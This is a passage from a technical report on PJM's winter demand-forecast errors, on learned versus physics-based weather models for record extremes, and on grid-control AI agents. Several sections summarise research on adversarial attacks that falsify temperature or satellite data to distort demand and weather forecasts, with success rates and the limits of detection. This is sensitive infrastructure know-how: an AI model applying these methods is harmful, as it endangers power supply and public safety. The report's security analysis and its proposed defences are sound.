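By a rough calculation, the forecast error accounted for a little under a third of the margin PJM lost by Friday evening, and new outages accounted for the rest. PJM had planned for 158,000 MW of capacity and 127,000 MW of demand, a margin of 31,000 MW. The forecast error took up 9,000 MW of that, and outages since the early morning took up another 19,600 MW. That left about 2,400 MW for exports and reserves, and PJM's requirement for fast reserves alone was 1,667 MW. The calculation assumes that the capacity figure already allowed for the outages known that morning.

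PJM could have managed either the bad forecast or the plant breakdowns alone on Friday. If every plant had run as promised, it would have had more than 20,000 MW to spare despite the bad forecast. With a perfect forecast and the same breakdowns, it would have had 11,000 MW to spare.

The generators' share was far larger on Saturday morning. By 5:45 the forecast for 8:00 was only about 1,800 MW too low, but the grid was at its most fragile.

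The forecast also had an indirect effect, because some plants need a day or more of warning. By Friday evening it was too late to start about 3,000 MW of slow plants. Another 1,692 MW was down for maintenance that PJM could interrupt only with 72 hours' notice. A better forecast might have led PJM to call this capacity in time. But even a perfect forecast would have shown a margin of 22,000 MW, so PJM might still have seen no need to call it.

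Earlier starts might also have prevented some breakdowns. Among plants that had not run in the four weeks before the storm, 70.5% had a forced outage. PJM sees this as support for test runs before winter. The comparison does not prove that test runs would help, since plants that seldom run may also be older and less reliable.

The same cold raised demand and froze equipment, so a reserve that could cover a typical forecast error or a typical number of breakdowns had to cover an extreme forecast error and an extreme number of breakdowns on the same evening.

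### January 2024 and January 2026

PJM did much better in its next severe test, in January 2024. Demand peaked at 134,777 MW on 17 January, almost as high as in Elliott, and PJM's *Winter Storm Gerri* (2024) reports a forecast error within 3%. Forced outages peaked at 16,119 MW, about a third of Elliott's, according to PA Environment Daily (2024). When the cold was most severe, PJM exported power equal to nearly 10% of its own needs.

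The storm was easier than Elliott, so the improvement is not a clean measure of how much better the forecasting had become. Chicago was slightly colder than during Elliott, but the low was 14°F instead of 7°F in Philadelphia and 6°F instead of −7°F in Columbus. The cold also lasted several days and did not coincide with Christmas. Gas wells froze less often, which helped the power plants.

In late January 2026, by contrast, PJM's forecasts were too high. On 22 January, it forecast a peak of 147,347 MW for the morning of the 27th, above its winter record of about 144,000 MW. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) attributes the increase to about 2,000 MW of demand growth since the record a year earlier and a forecast temperature 2°F lower, which PJM counted as roughly another 2,000 MW. After allowing for wind, the temperature was 6°F warmer than forecast. On 27 January, PJM forecast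 148,000 MW for the 30th, as PA Environment Daily (2026) reported, but that day was 5°F warmer than forecast. The highest momentary demand of the cold spell was 140,049 MW, on the 29th.

Temperature does not explain the whole error on the 27th. In *Winter Loads in 2025 Long-Term Load Forecast*, a PJM presentation, Mooney (2025) estimated that demand changed by an average of about 1,050 MW per degree Fahrenheit over three winters, so six degrees would account for about 6,300 MW. But *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), by PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, shows that hourly demand stayed below 140,000 MW throughout, so the forecast was more than 7,000 MW too high.

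PJM considers closed schools and offices the most likely explanation for the rest. It must publish its next-day forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures later, between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. The announcements have no common format, and staff cannot easily estimate their effect in megawatts. The phone data that improved the French forecasts would also have arrived days late.

The largest next-day forecast error at a peak hour in January was 7.65%, nearly as large as the errors during Winter Storm Elliott, according to *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026). The average error over all hours of the month was only 1.73%, because only a few days had large errors.

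The high forecasts cost money. By the morning of 23 January, PJM had told gas-fired plants to run from the 24th to the 27th, when gas at many trading points cost more than $100 per million British thermal units. It also restricted about 5,000 MW of oil-fired plants to emergencies to save their fuel. About 24,000 MW of plants were out of service during the cold spell, so some of this caution may have been worth the money.

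### Falsified temperatures

In January 2026 the demand forecast was wrong mainly because the temperatures fed into it were wrong. An attacker could try to cause the same error deliberately. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) say their paper, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, was the first to study such an attack. They assumed that the attacker could not access the grid operator's computers or see inside the model, and could only alter the temperature forecasts the operator received from an online weather service, by no more than a few degrees.

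Chen and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on Swiss demand from January 2015 to May 2017. In one version of the attack, the attacker uses past demand and weather data to train a copy of the model, then uses the copy to find false temperatures that would distort the forecast. In the other, the attacker can send inputs to the real model and observe how the forecast changes. They consider this access plausible where companies sell forecasting as an online service. It would be harder to get against an operator that runs its own models, as PJM does.

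With changes of up to 4°F (2.2°C), the average error rose as follows:

| Model | True temperatures | Attack using a copy | Attack by querying the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with longer memory) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The copy worked well partly because Chen and colleagues trained it on the same data as the original. A real attacker would probably have worse data.

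Some of the damage came from flaws in the models themselves. Changing the temperature by only 1°F shifted the forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours, which was at least 5% of Swiss demand of 6,500 to 9,500 MW. Even on PJM's hottest days, one degree changes actual demand by less than 2%. Swiss customers are unlikely to be so much more sensitive, so the attack was probably exploiting responses that the networks had learned wrongly and that ordinary test data, on which all three had seemed accurate, did not reveal.

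Chen and colleagues then fed the forecasts into a simulated power system with seven generators and a reserve of 3%. The operator chose the next day's generators from the forecast and could use only those to meet actual demand. When the attacker lowered the forecast, the system had to cut off customers on 27 to 31% of days in a ten-week test. When the attacker raised it, customers kept their power, but on some days the operator paid several hours' worth of extra running costs.

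The simulation exaggerates the danger for a large grid. The simulated operator could not start extra plants during the day, import power or overrule the forecast, and PJM did all three during Elliott. PJM's planned margin on 23 December was 24% of forecast demand, eight times the simulated reserve. However, Elliott shows how quickly a margin can disappear. An attacker who waited for a cold day when plants were already failing would need a much smaller forecast error.

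A follow-up by Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, added the limits of transmission lines. It used a standard test grid with 14 connection points and enough generating capacity for 1.5 times the yearly peak. With true temperatures, no customers lost power on any of 122 test days. An attacker who knew the grid's layout and changed temperatures by up to 5°F caused cuts on more than 100 days. Falsifying the forecast for a single point was enough on more than 40 days. Spare capacity elsewhere did not prevent the cuts because full transmission lines could not deliver its power. A forecast that is nearly right for the whole grid can therefore still cause cuts if it is wrong for one part of it.

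Attackers could also withhold data instead of falsifying it. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) describes a way to find which data would do the most damage if withheld, given a limit on how much the attacker can withhold. It proposes training the model on attacked inputs as a defence.

### Forecasts that guide recovery from a blackout

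After a blackout, engineers reconnect customers in stages because generation and demand must balance at every step. Demand can be unusually high at first because every heater and refrigerator starts at once. Homes reconnected in the morning may briefly draw more than twice their normal power. Engineers therefore need to forecast each group's demand before reconnecting it.

Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, tested what happens when an attacker tampers with those forecasts. As in the Swiss experiments, the attacker could change only weather data and could query the forecasting model but not see inside it. The model's input covered 72 hours of four weather variables, or 288 values. Earlier attacks altered many values, which makes them easier to spot. Chao and colleagues altered only the few that affected the forecast most.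 On average, changing ten values increased the forecast error 2.4 times as much as a standard attack did on one type of network, and 3.4 times as much on another.

They then simulated recovery on a test network with 123 connection points, divided into four small grids that restart separately. They falsified the forecasts at seven points, used the false figures to plan the recovery, and checked whether the plan would work with actual demand. One small grid recovered fully. In another, eight changed values left 1.2% of demand unmet, and in a third, six left 21.6% unmet. In the worst case, four changed values left 81% unmet. The standard attack changed 72 values and did about as much damage in two of the grids, but none in the others.

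In the worst case, the grid failed at a stage where the plan assumed a demand of 2,822 kilowatts and the actual demand was 2,844, a difference of less than 1%. The inverters that held the small grid's voltage and frequency steady could not raise their output quickly enough to cover the difference. The Swiss models had errors of 1.5% or more without any attack, and forecasts for a few streets are usually less accurate than forecasts for a country. An ordinary forecasting error could therefore have stopped the same recovery. Chao and colleagues assumed an accurate forecast before the attack, so their results reflect the plan's narrow margins at least as much as the attack itself. Real engineers could also respond by reconnecting fewer customers at that stage, which the simulation counts as a failure of the plan.

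### What three degrees can do

A figure published by PJM allows a simple estimate for a full-size grid. On PJM's hottest days, demand changes by about 2,600 MW for each degree Fahrenheit. This figure comes from weekday daytime hours between July 2021 and July 2022 and does not apply to winter storms. At other temperatures, PJM's figures range from about 400 to 1,300 MW per degree. For cold weather, Mooney's 1,050 MW is the better guide.

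If the temperature on a hot afternoon reaches 95°F instead of the forecast 92°F, the demand forecast will be 7,800 MW too low (3°F × 2,600 MW per degree). That is the consumption of more than six million homes, at the rate of 800,000 homes per 1,000 MW that Energy Connects gives for the PJM region. In winter, a temperature forecast 3°F too warm would make PJM's demand forecast about 3,150 MW too low. This is roughly a third of the forecast error on the first evening of Elliott, but nearly twice the fast reserves PJM was required to hold.

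The calculation is the same whether the weather service made an honest mistake or someone changed 95°F to 92°F before the forecast reached PJM. But PJM averages forecasts from three vendors, which makes an attack harder. If all three have equal weight, changing one forecast by 3°F moves the average by only 1°F, or 2,600 MW of demand on a hot day. To move the average by 3°F, the attacker would have to change that forecast by 9°F, which would stand out against the other two. Weighting vendors by past accuracy reduces the influence of a falsified forecast only after its errors become apparent. On the first day, a vendor with a good record still has the most influence.

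These figures are for an attacker who shifts every temperature by the same amount. The Swiss results suggest that a chosen pattern of changes within the same three-degree limit could damage a neural network's forecasts more than a uniform shift.

### Storm or false feed?

An operator cannot tell from the size or persistence of a forecast error whether it is an ordinary error during a winter storm or the result of falsified data. In January 2026, PJM's temperature forecasts were too cold for a week, even one day ahead, and PJM treated this as ordinary forecasting error. An attacker willing to falsify data over several days could produce the same pattern of errors.

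Comparing the three vendors' forecasts works if the attacker has reached only one vendor, but not if all three forecasts share an error. The vendors may rely on some of the same public weather models and observations, which an attacker could also target, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a forecast is genuine.

Thermometers can show that a forecast was wrong, but only once the forecast hour arrives, and they do not show why. A more useful check is to get the same forecast by a second route, such as the vendor's website or a telephone call. The two copies will match if the vendor did forecast 92°F and differ if someone altered the data in transit. Cryptographic authentication would automate this comparison, but Chao and colleagues note that weather data often lack it. Neither method detects an intruder inside the vendor's own systems.

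The demand forecast itself can also help reveal falsified data. An engineer can estimate from past data how much demand should change with temperature. If a one-degree change moves the neural network's forecast by 5% when the historical figure is below 2%, either the input is adversarial or the model is unreliable at that point, and the operator should not use the forecast in either case. This check would catch the most effective attacks on the Swiss models, but not a plain shift of three degrees, to which the network would respond normally.

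None of these checks would have helped in Elliott, because they compare temperature feeds and the main fault lay in how the models converted cold into demand. The operator also rarely has time to find out whether bad data came from a mistake or an attack before it has to act. If the temperature on a hot day is uncertain by 3°F, PJM needs about 7,800 MW of extra capacity whatever the cause. The cause matters more the next day. After an honest mistake, PJM can keep using the vendor, but after an attack it has to assume that every other feed arriving by the same route may also be false.

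## AI weather forecasts: record-breaking weather and forged observations

An error of a few degrees in a weather forecast can make a grid operator's demand forecast wrong by thousands of megawatts. Weather forecasts now often come from machine-learning models, which can fail when the weather is more extreme than anything in their training data or when someone has falsified the observations they start from.

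### Learned and physics-based models

Every weather model starts from an estimate of the current weather. A forecasting centre gathers readings from satellites, ground stations, balloons, aircraft and ships. It combines them with its latest short-range forecast to estimate temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at each point of a global grid. Meteorologists call this process data assimilation and its result the analysis.

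A physics-based model then solves the equations that govern the atmosphere, step by step, on a supercomputer. Most learned models contain no such equations. Developers train them on decades of past analyses to predict each one from those just before it. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the next starting point and repeats the process (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). Most developers train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

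Learned models take much less computing power to run than physics-based ones. The US weather agency, NOAA, told TechSpot that its learned model produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based model, the Global Forecast System. That figure does not include the energy used in training.

ECMWF and NOAA both run learned models alongside physics-based ones. ECMWF (2026) upgraded its physics-based system and its learned one, AIFS, on the same day in May 2026. NOAA put three AI systems into operation in December 2025. One of them, AIGFS, is a Google DeepMind model that NOAA fine-tuned (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). The other two are ensembles, which are sets of forecasts, often about 50, that differ slightly in their starting points or in the model's random choices. If ten of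 50 forecasts exceed 40°C, the forecast probability of exceeding 40°C is 20%.

### Records in 2018 and 2020

Record-breaking weather tests whether a learned model can go beyond its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and counted any 2020 value beyond these as a record. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can break the record in many neighbouring cells.

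The study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, which was then ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast. Over all days, the learned models were generally more accurate than HRES, although Pangu-Weather was less accurate on temperature. On record days, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead. The learned models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

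Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In their view, these models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, as if a soft cap held each forecast near the most extreme value in the training data. Physical equations have no such cap. The team expected learned ensembles to have similar difficulties because their training data covers the same history.

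### What a forecast of the average does on a record day

Critics replied that the three learned models forecast something different from HRES. Developers train such models to minimise the squared or absolute error, and the forecast with the smallest squared error is the average of all possible outcomes.

Suppose ten afternoons begin with conditions that no forecaster could tell apart. Nine reach 38°C and one reaches 42°C, breaking the local record of 40°C. A forecast of 38.4°C every day has the lowest root mean square error, 1.2 degrees, but it never predicts a record and is 3.6 degrees too low on the record day. A forecast of 42°C every day has no error on the record day but a root mean square error of 3.8 degrees over the ten days. Anyone who compared the two on the record day alone would choose the worse forecaster. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

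The same effect makes errors grow with the size of the record. If the possible temperatures follow a bell curve around 38°C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, a perfect forecast of the average is, on average, 3.1 degrees too low on days above 40°C and 4.7 degrees too low on days above 42°C. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against a soft cap. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found would appear even in a model that extrapolates well.

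Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma, so they ran two other tests. They compared HRES with GraphCast on events that both had forecast as records. They also plotted how many records each model caught against how many false alarms it raised. HRES did better in both.

Averaging explains why the learned models fell short on record days, but it does not explain why HRES did better. HRES was a single run, so it gave one possible outcome instead of the average. Let *y* be the temperature that occurs, μ the average of the possible outcomes and σ their standard deviation. If a single run *X* is a random draw from those outcomes, its expected squared error is

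$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-y)^2\big] = (\mu-y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the average forecast, so the single run's expected squared error is larger by σ² whatever *y* turns out to be, including on record days. In the example above, a forecaster who picked 38°C or 42°C at random, with the right odds, would have a root-mean-square error of 3.8 degrees on the record day, against 3.6 for the average.

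HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. It may have started from better information or forecast extremes too often, which helps on record days. The data used in place of the true weather may have favoured it. Or the learned models may have misjudged the true average, which would support Zhang and colleagues.

### Misses and false alarms

Zhang later joined other researchers in a study of why the published comparisons disagree. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer learned model, Aurora, on the same 2022 forecasts and against the same reference data. Their published rates translate into the following counts for every 100 records that occurred, over lead times of one to ten days:

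| Model | Heat: caught | Heat: false alarms | Cold: caught | Cold: false alarms | Wind: caught | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 | 51 | 43 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

HRES caught the most records of every kind but also raised the most false alarms. It forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred. HRES ranks first on a score that counts only record days, which leaves out those false alarms. Biegert and colleagues also used a score that counts false alarms, and on that score HRES ranked behind all three learned models at longer lead times. But it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, so it is not neutral either.

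Which model is better therefore depends on how much a user loses from each kind of mistake. For every 100 heat records, HRES caught 26 more than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms, so it was the better choice for anyone who loses more than about 3.3 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm. A grid operator could easily be in that position, because missing a heat record leads it to forecast too little demand, which usually costs more than forecasting too much.

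An operator could also get more warnings from Aurora by acting whenever its forecast came within a degree or two of the record. This should work fairly well, because Biegert and colleagues found that after they corrected each of the four models for its tendency to forecast too high or too low, all four provided roughly the same information about records. Three of them had reported earlier, in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), that GraphCast beat HRES after a similar correction for every variable, record type and lead time they considered. Both studies fitted the correction to the same data they used to compare the models, so a weather service could expect a smaller gain on future records.

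### Learned ensembles on the records of 2022

An ensemble avoids the problem of the average because some members can exceed the record even when most do not. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using temperature forecasts over land for 2022, up to five days ahead. A temperature counted as a record if it was above the 1979 to 2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

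Depending on lead time, 39 to 45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble. The share was 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen.

Wessel and colleagues also used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. In the ten-afternoon example, a constant 10% chance of a record scores 0.09, a constant 0% scores 0.10 and a constant 100% scores 0.90, so exaggerating the chance of a record worsens the score. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's score for records by 24%, and WeatherGen improved on it by 21%.

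Weather services seldom publish raw forecasts, however. Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics-based ensemble with a simple statistical method, fitted to its forecasts for 2018 and 2019. The share of records that exceeded every ensemble member's forecast then fell to between 9 and 16%, about the same as for the learned models. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its Brier score improved by only 14%. A weather service could therefore close much of the gap in missed records without a learned model.

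On 19 July 2022, temperatures in London broke the previous record. Every member of the physics-based ensemble forecast temperatures that were too low, both 36 and 12 hours ahead, but the learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. In Brussels on the same day, the learned ensembles at first forecast temperatures that were too high, but became more accurate closer to the date.

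Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on heat, cold and wind in 2022. They used the records from 1979 to 2021 as thresholds, then raised the thresholds in steps to see whether the learned models lost their advantage further from past experience. Their main score covers both the probability and the size of a record and counts false alarms. Two days ahead, the four models improved on the physics-based ensemble by 18 to 34% for heat records, and by 55 to 62% for heat two standard deviations beyond the old record. If the models had a soft cap, the improvement should have shrunk as the thresholds rose.

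Most of that advantage came from days when no record was broken. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement on heat records two days ahead came from assigning lower probability to records that did not occur. At the highest threshold, the physics-based ensemble predicted heat records about eight times as often as they occurred. Avoiding these false alarms is useful, but it is weaker evidence that learned models can predict an unprecedented heatwave. The evidence for cold is stronger, because all four models also did better on the days when temperatures fell that far below the old record.

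The gains for wind were smaller and less consistent. Two days ahead, three of the models improved on the physics-based ensemble by 16 to 19%, while GenCast-mini, a small version of Google's GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, for winds far beyond the old record, two of those three were also about 5% worse than the ensemble.

### Which data count as the truth

No instrument measures the weather in every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against an analysis, which estimates the weather in every cell. Analyses differ on which events were records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the analysis that HRES started from, but only 317,268 were in both.

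The choice of reference data can reverse a ranking. The learned ensembles clearly beat the physics-based one when Wessel and colleagues scored them against the HRES analysis, which developers had used to fine-tune the learned ensembles. Against ERA5, they lost their lead on the probability of records in forecasts for midnight Greenwich time. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, and the learned ensembles were ahead again, but by less. Between 50 and 52% of station records were above every member of a learned ensemble, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. For a utility concerned with one city, the station figures are probably a better guide than the grid-cell figures.

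Van Velthoven and colleagues used the same idea to revisit the 2020 records. The three learned models that Zhang and colleagues tested had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, but larger errors when scored against the HRES analysis. The choice of reference therefore accounts for much of the advantage of HRES on temperature. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors against either reference. Single forecasts from learned models seem to underestimate record winds, possibly because of averaging, poor extrapolation or both.

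The evidence that learned ensembles forecast record heat well is good but narrow. Both October studies cover only 2022. At the highest threshold, Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 heat cases, some probably from the same heatwave. They scored forecasts at two times a day on a coarse grid, which misses the gusts that bring down power lines. A local record may also resemble weather elsewhere in a model's global training data. GraphCast forecast the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well, and Zhang and colleagues mention similar past storms elsewhere as a possible reason. Weather with no precedent anywhere would be a harder test. Zhang's team told Physics World that it is now testing learned ensembles too.

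### Forged observations

An attacker could mislead a learned weather model by changing the observations it starts from. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tried this on GenCast in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. GenCast produces each 12-hour step of a forecast by refining random noise, so repeated runs give an ensemble of forecasts. This randomness makes an attack harder, because the forged observations have to work whatever noise the model draws.

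Imgrund and colleagues imagined an attacker who controls one of the roughly 100 satellites that feed ECMWF's analysis. Satellites supply about 90% of the data in the analysis, and a single satellite accounts on average for more than 1% of the observation error. They limited the attacker to much less than that. The changes could increase the noise in the analysis by at most 0.25% of the usual gap between the analysis and a short-range forecast, and they had to average zero for each variable.

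The paper describes the successful attacks as altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite's data. In the experiment, though, the 0.1% was a limit on the size of the changes, which the attacker could spread over the whole grid of more than 5 million values. By the square-root rule from the example of a hundred inputs, coordinated changes on that scale could do more than 2,000 times as much harm as random ones of the same size. This is only a rough guide, since GenCast is much more complicated than a weighted sum.

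Imgrund and colleagues chose 100 large towns and cities at random, picked a date in 2022 for each, and tried to make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain there two days after that date. They counted a forecast as extreme if it passed a threshold based on the top 1% of yearly peaks. On average, the attack reached the threshold for wind and temperature with about a third of the permitted noise, and for rain with less than a fifth. With all the permitted noise, it raised the forecast temperature by an average of 24.6°C, the 12-hour wind speed by 111 km/h and the 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm.

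They also hid three real disasters by changing the data two and a half days before the peak. In the altered forecasts, Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, dropped its rain at sea and faded before reaching land, and Hurricane Katrina (2005) no longer headed for New Orleans. The attack also erased the European heatwave of 2006, but that forecast showed 5 to 10°C around the North Sea in summer, which any forecaster would question. These cases show that an attack can hide a disaster, but three are too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

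Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a defender could detect the forgeries by comparing the total noise in the forged data with its normal level. They assumed the defender knew the normal level exactly, which no real forecasting centre does. The test caught about 3% of the forgeries for wind and temperature and 0.2% of those for rain. It caught at least 95% of the forgeries made with two older attack methods, except for one method's temperature forgeries, where it caught 46%.

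Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection will not work, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion because their test measures only the amount of noise, not its pattern. Real weather varies smoothly from place to place, and forged data may not. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) found in *FABLE* that an earlier attack on a rainfall model left visible changes away from its target and disturbed the normal similarity between neighbouring places. Checks on such patterns might catch forgeries that a noise test misses, but Deng and colleagues designed their own attack to preserve those patterns while still changing the forecast at chosen locations.

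### What a real attacker would need

All these attacks assume complete knowledge of the model, which is realistic for weather models because many developers publish them. ECMWF, for example, offers the current version of AIFS for download (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*). Keeping a model secret would help a great deal, because an attacker who could only see the output of a model that runs every 12 hours would need about 500 days to collect 1,000 responses, by Imgrund and colleagues' estimate. But if a service fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result secret, the public version may be close enough for an attacker to practise on. The attack on Swiss demand forecasts worked well with a copy of the model.

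The assumption about access to the data is much less realistic. Imgrund and colleagues changed the finished analysis, whereas an attacker who controls a satellite can change only its raw readings. Data assimilation would then blend the forged readings with those of other satellites and with the previous forecast, which could weaken or scramble a carefully fitted pattern. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their tight limit on noise allows for this, but they did not run the forged data through an assimilation system. Their experiment therefore shows that GenCast is very sensitive to its starting data, but not that an attacker could exploit that sensitivity through one compromised satellite. Assimilation may become less of an obstacle, because researchers are developing models that forecast directly from raw observations.

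The attack would also be hard to time. Its changes are fitted to one particular analysis, but the attacker has to send the forged readings before that analysis exists, and so would have to guess what it will be. The centre also issues a new forecast at least every 12 hours, so the attacker must keep up the deception until people have acted on it. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that continuing the attack could also help the attacker, since each analysis builds on the previous forecast and small errors might accumulate.

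Later studies attack forecasts without altering data for the whole globe, but they keep the other assumptions. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, a learned model whose forecasts had barely changed in earlier tests when random noise was added to the starting data. They could steer its forecasts by changing only surface temperature, or only the values over South America. The altered area showed up as a patch unless they required the changes to be smooth. Like Imgrund and colleagues, they started from the finished analysis and had complete knowledge of the model.

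None of these studies tested a physics-based model on forged data, so they do not show whether one would resist it better. There are two reasons to expect that it would. Physical equations limit how quickly a region can warm, so a city cannot become 25 degrees hotter in two days unless enough heat reaches it. An attack that exploits a learned model's mistakes would also probably not work on a model that does not make them. But a physics-based model starts from the same observations, and small changes in the starting state can grow in it too, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

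### Running both kinds of model

Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and learned models in parallel. The learned models they tested tended to get the same record-breaking events wrong, perhaps because they shared training data, so adding a physics-based model to a learned one should help more than adding another learned model. This reason for running both applies even if learned ensembles are now better at forecasting heat.

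NOAA's third AI system does this by merging a learned ensemble with a physics-based one. In initial testing, the merged ensemble consistently beat either one alone, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

Comparing learned and physics-based forecasts could also expose forged data, depending on when the service compares them. A service that ran the physics-based model only when the learned one forecast something extreme would catch an invented hurricane but miss a hidden one, because a calm forecast would not prompt a check. Imgrund and colleagues raise this objection, but it does not apply to a service that runs both models every time, as ECMWF does. If the forged data misled only the learned model, a hidden hurricane would still appear in the physics-based forecast.

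Imgrund and colleagues object more persuasively that a disagreement between models does not show which one is right. In London in July 2022, the learned ensembles pointed to extreme heat, while the physics-based ensemble's forecast was too cool. A grid operator who treated every such disagreement as a sign of forgery would have discarded the better forecast. The operator would do better to prepare for the more dangerous forecast while engineers look for the cause of the disagreement.

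Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share their starting data, known as the analysis, and a forged satellite reading would reach both through it. When ECMWF deliberately improved its physics-based system in May 2026, the new analysis caused distribution shift for AIFS and made forecasts from its existing versions worse. Its developers had to retrain AIFS with five months of trial data from the new system. Even after retraining, Chantry and colleagues report, errors in Arctic surface temperature were up to 30% larger than before when measured against the analysis, though the losses were less evident against observations.

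## A grid operator's AI assistant tested with faults and attacks

A grid can generate enough power for all its customers and still fail because one line carries too much of it, a problem called congestion. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and it may touch a tree or its protective equipment may disconnect it. The power it carried then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, and the failures can spread into a blackout. Wind and solar farms make congestion more common because many are far from the cities that use their power.

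Operators mostly deal with congestion by redispatch, paying a plant on one side of the overloaded line to produce less and a plant on the other side to produce more. Managing congestion in Germany cost €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). Rerouting power is usually much cheaper. A substation often has two busbars, the metal bars that lines and power stations connect to, and operators can reroute power by changing which bar each line or station uses.

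Suppose a hydro plant producing 80 MW and a wind farm producing 120 MW feed one substation. Two lines with equal resistance run from the substation to the same city, with limits of 90 MW and 130 MW. If everything connects to one bar, the 200 MW splits evenly and the smaller line exceeds its limit by 10 MW. Redispatch would mean cutting the plants' combined output by 20 MW and buying that power elsewhere. The operator can instead connect the hydro plant and the smaller line to one bar, and the wind farm and the larger line to the other. The lines then carry 80 MW and 120 MW, and neither plant changes its output.

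Finding such a solution in a real network is hard because the number of possible layouts grows enormously with the number of substations. In *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) noted that RTE already rerouted power this way to some extent, but that no existing optimisation program could handle the full problem. They proposed training AI agents to do it and ran a competition to test this approach.

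### Grid2Op

The competitions continued until 2023, and from 2020 they used Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator from RTE. The simulation runs in five-minute steps, as Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero explain in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025). Each step has its own generation and demand, based on historical data. The agent receives readings such as the load on every line, and can switch a line on or off, move a connection to the other busbar, or do nothing. A line that stays overloaded for three steps disconnects. The run ends early if the grid collapses or any customer loses supply.

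Most of the agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. In Grid2Op the reward may be higher when less energy is lost on the lines, and zero after a blackout. Training adjusts the agent to maximise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

where *r* is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The sum matters because a switch that relieves one line now may overload another an hour later.

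*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared several agents on a standard test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Each scenario lasted 28 days. With an agent that never acted, the grid kept running for 10.5% of that time on average. A "curriculum" agent, which first imitates good decisions and then improves by trial and error, kept it running for 51%. The best agent, modelled on the board-game program AlphaZero, reached 98%. It simulated several moves ahead before choosing one.

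### Three ways to disturb the readings

Tjhay and colleagues tested how such an agent copes with wrong measurements. They ran a curriculum agent, of the kind described in *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), on the 14-substation grid. They placed another program, a perturbation agent, between the simulator and the curriculum agent to alter the readings. This program did not change the grid, so any harm had to come from the curriculum agent's decisions.

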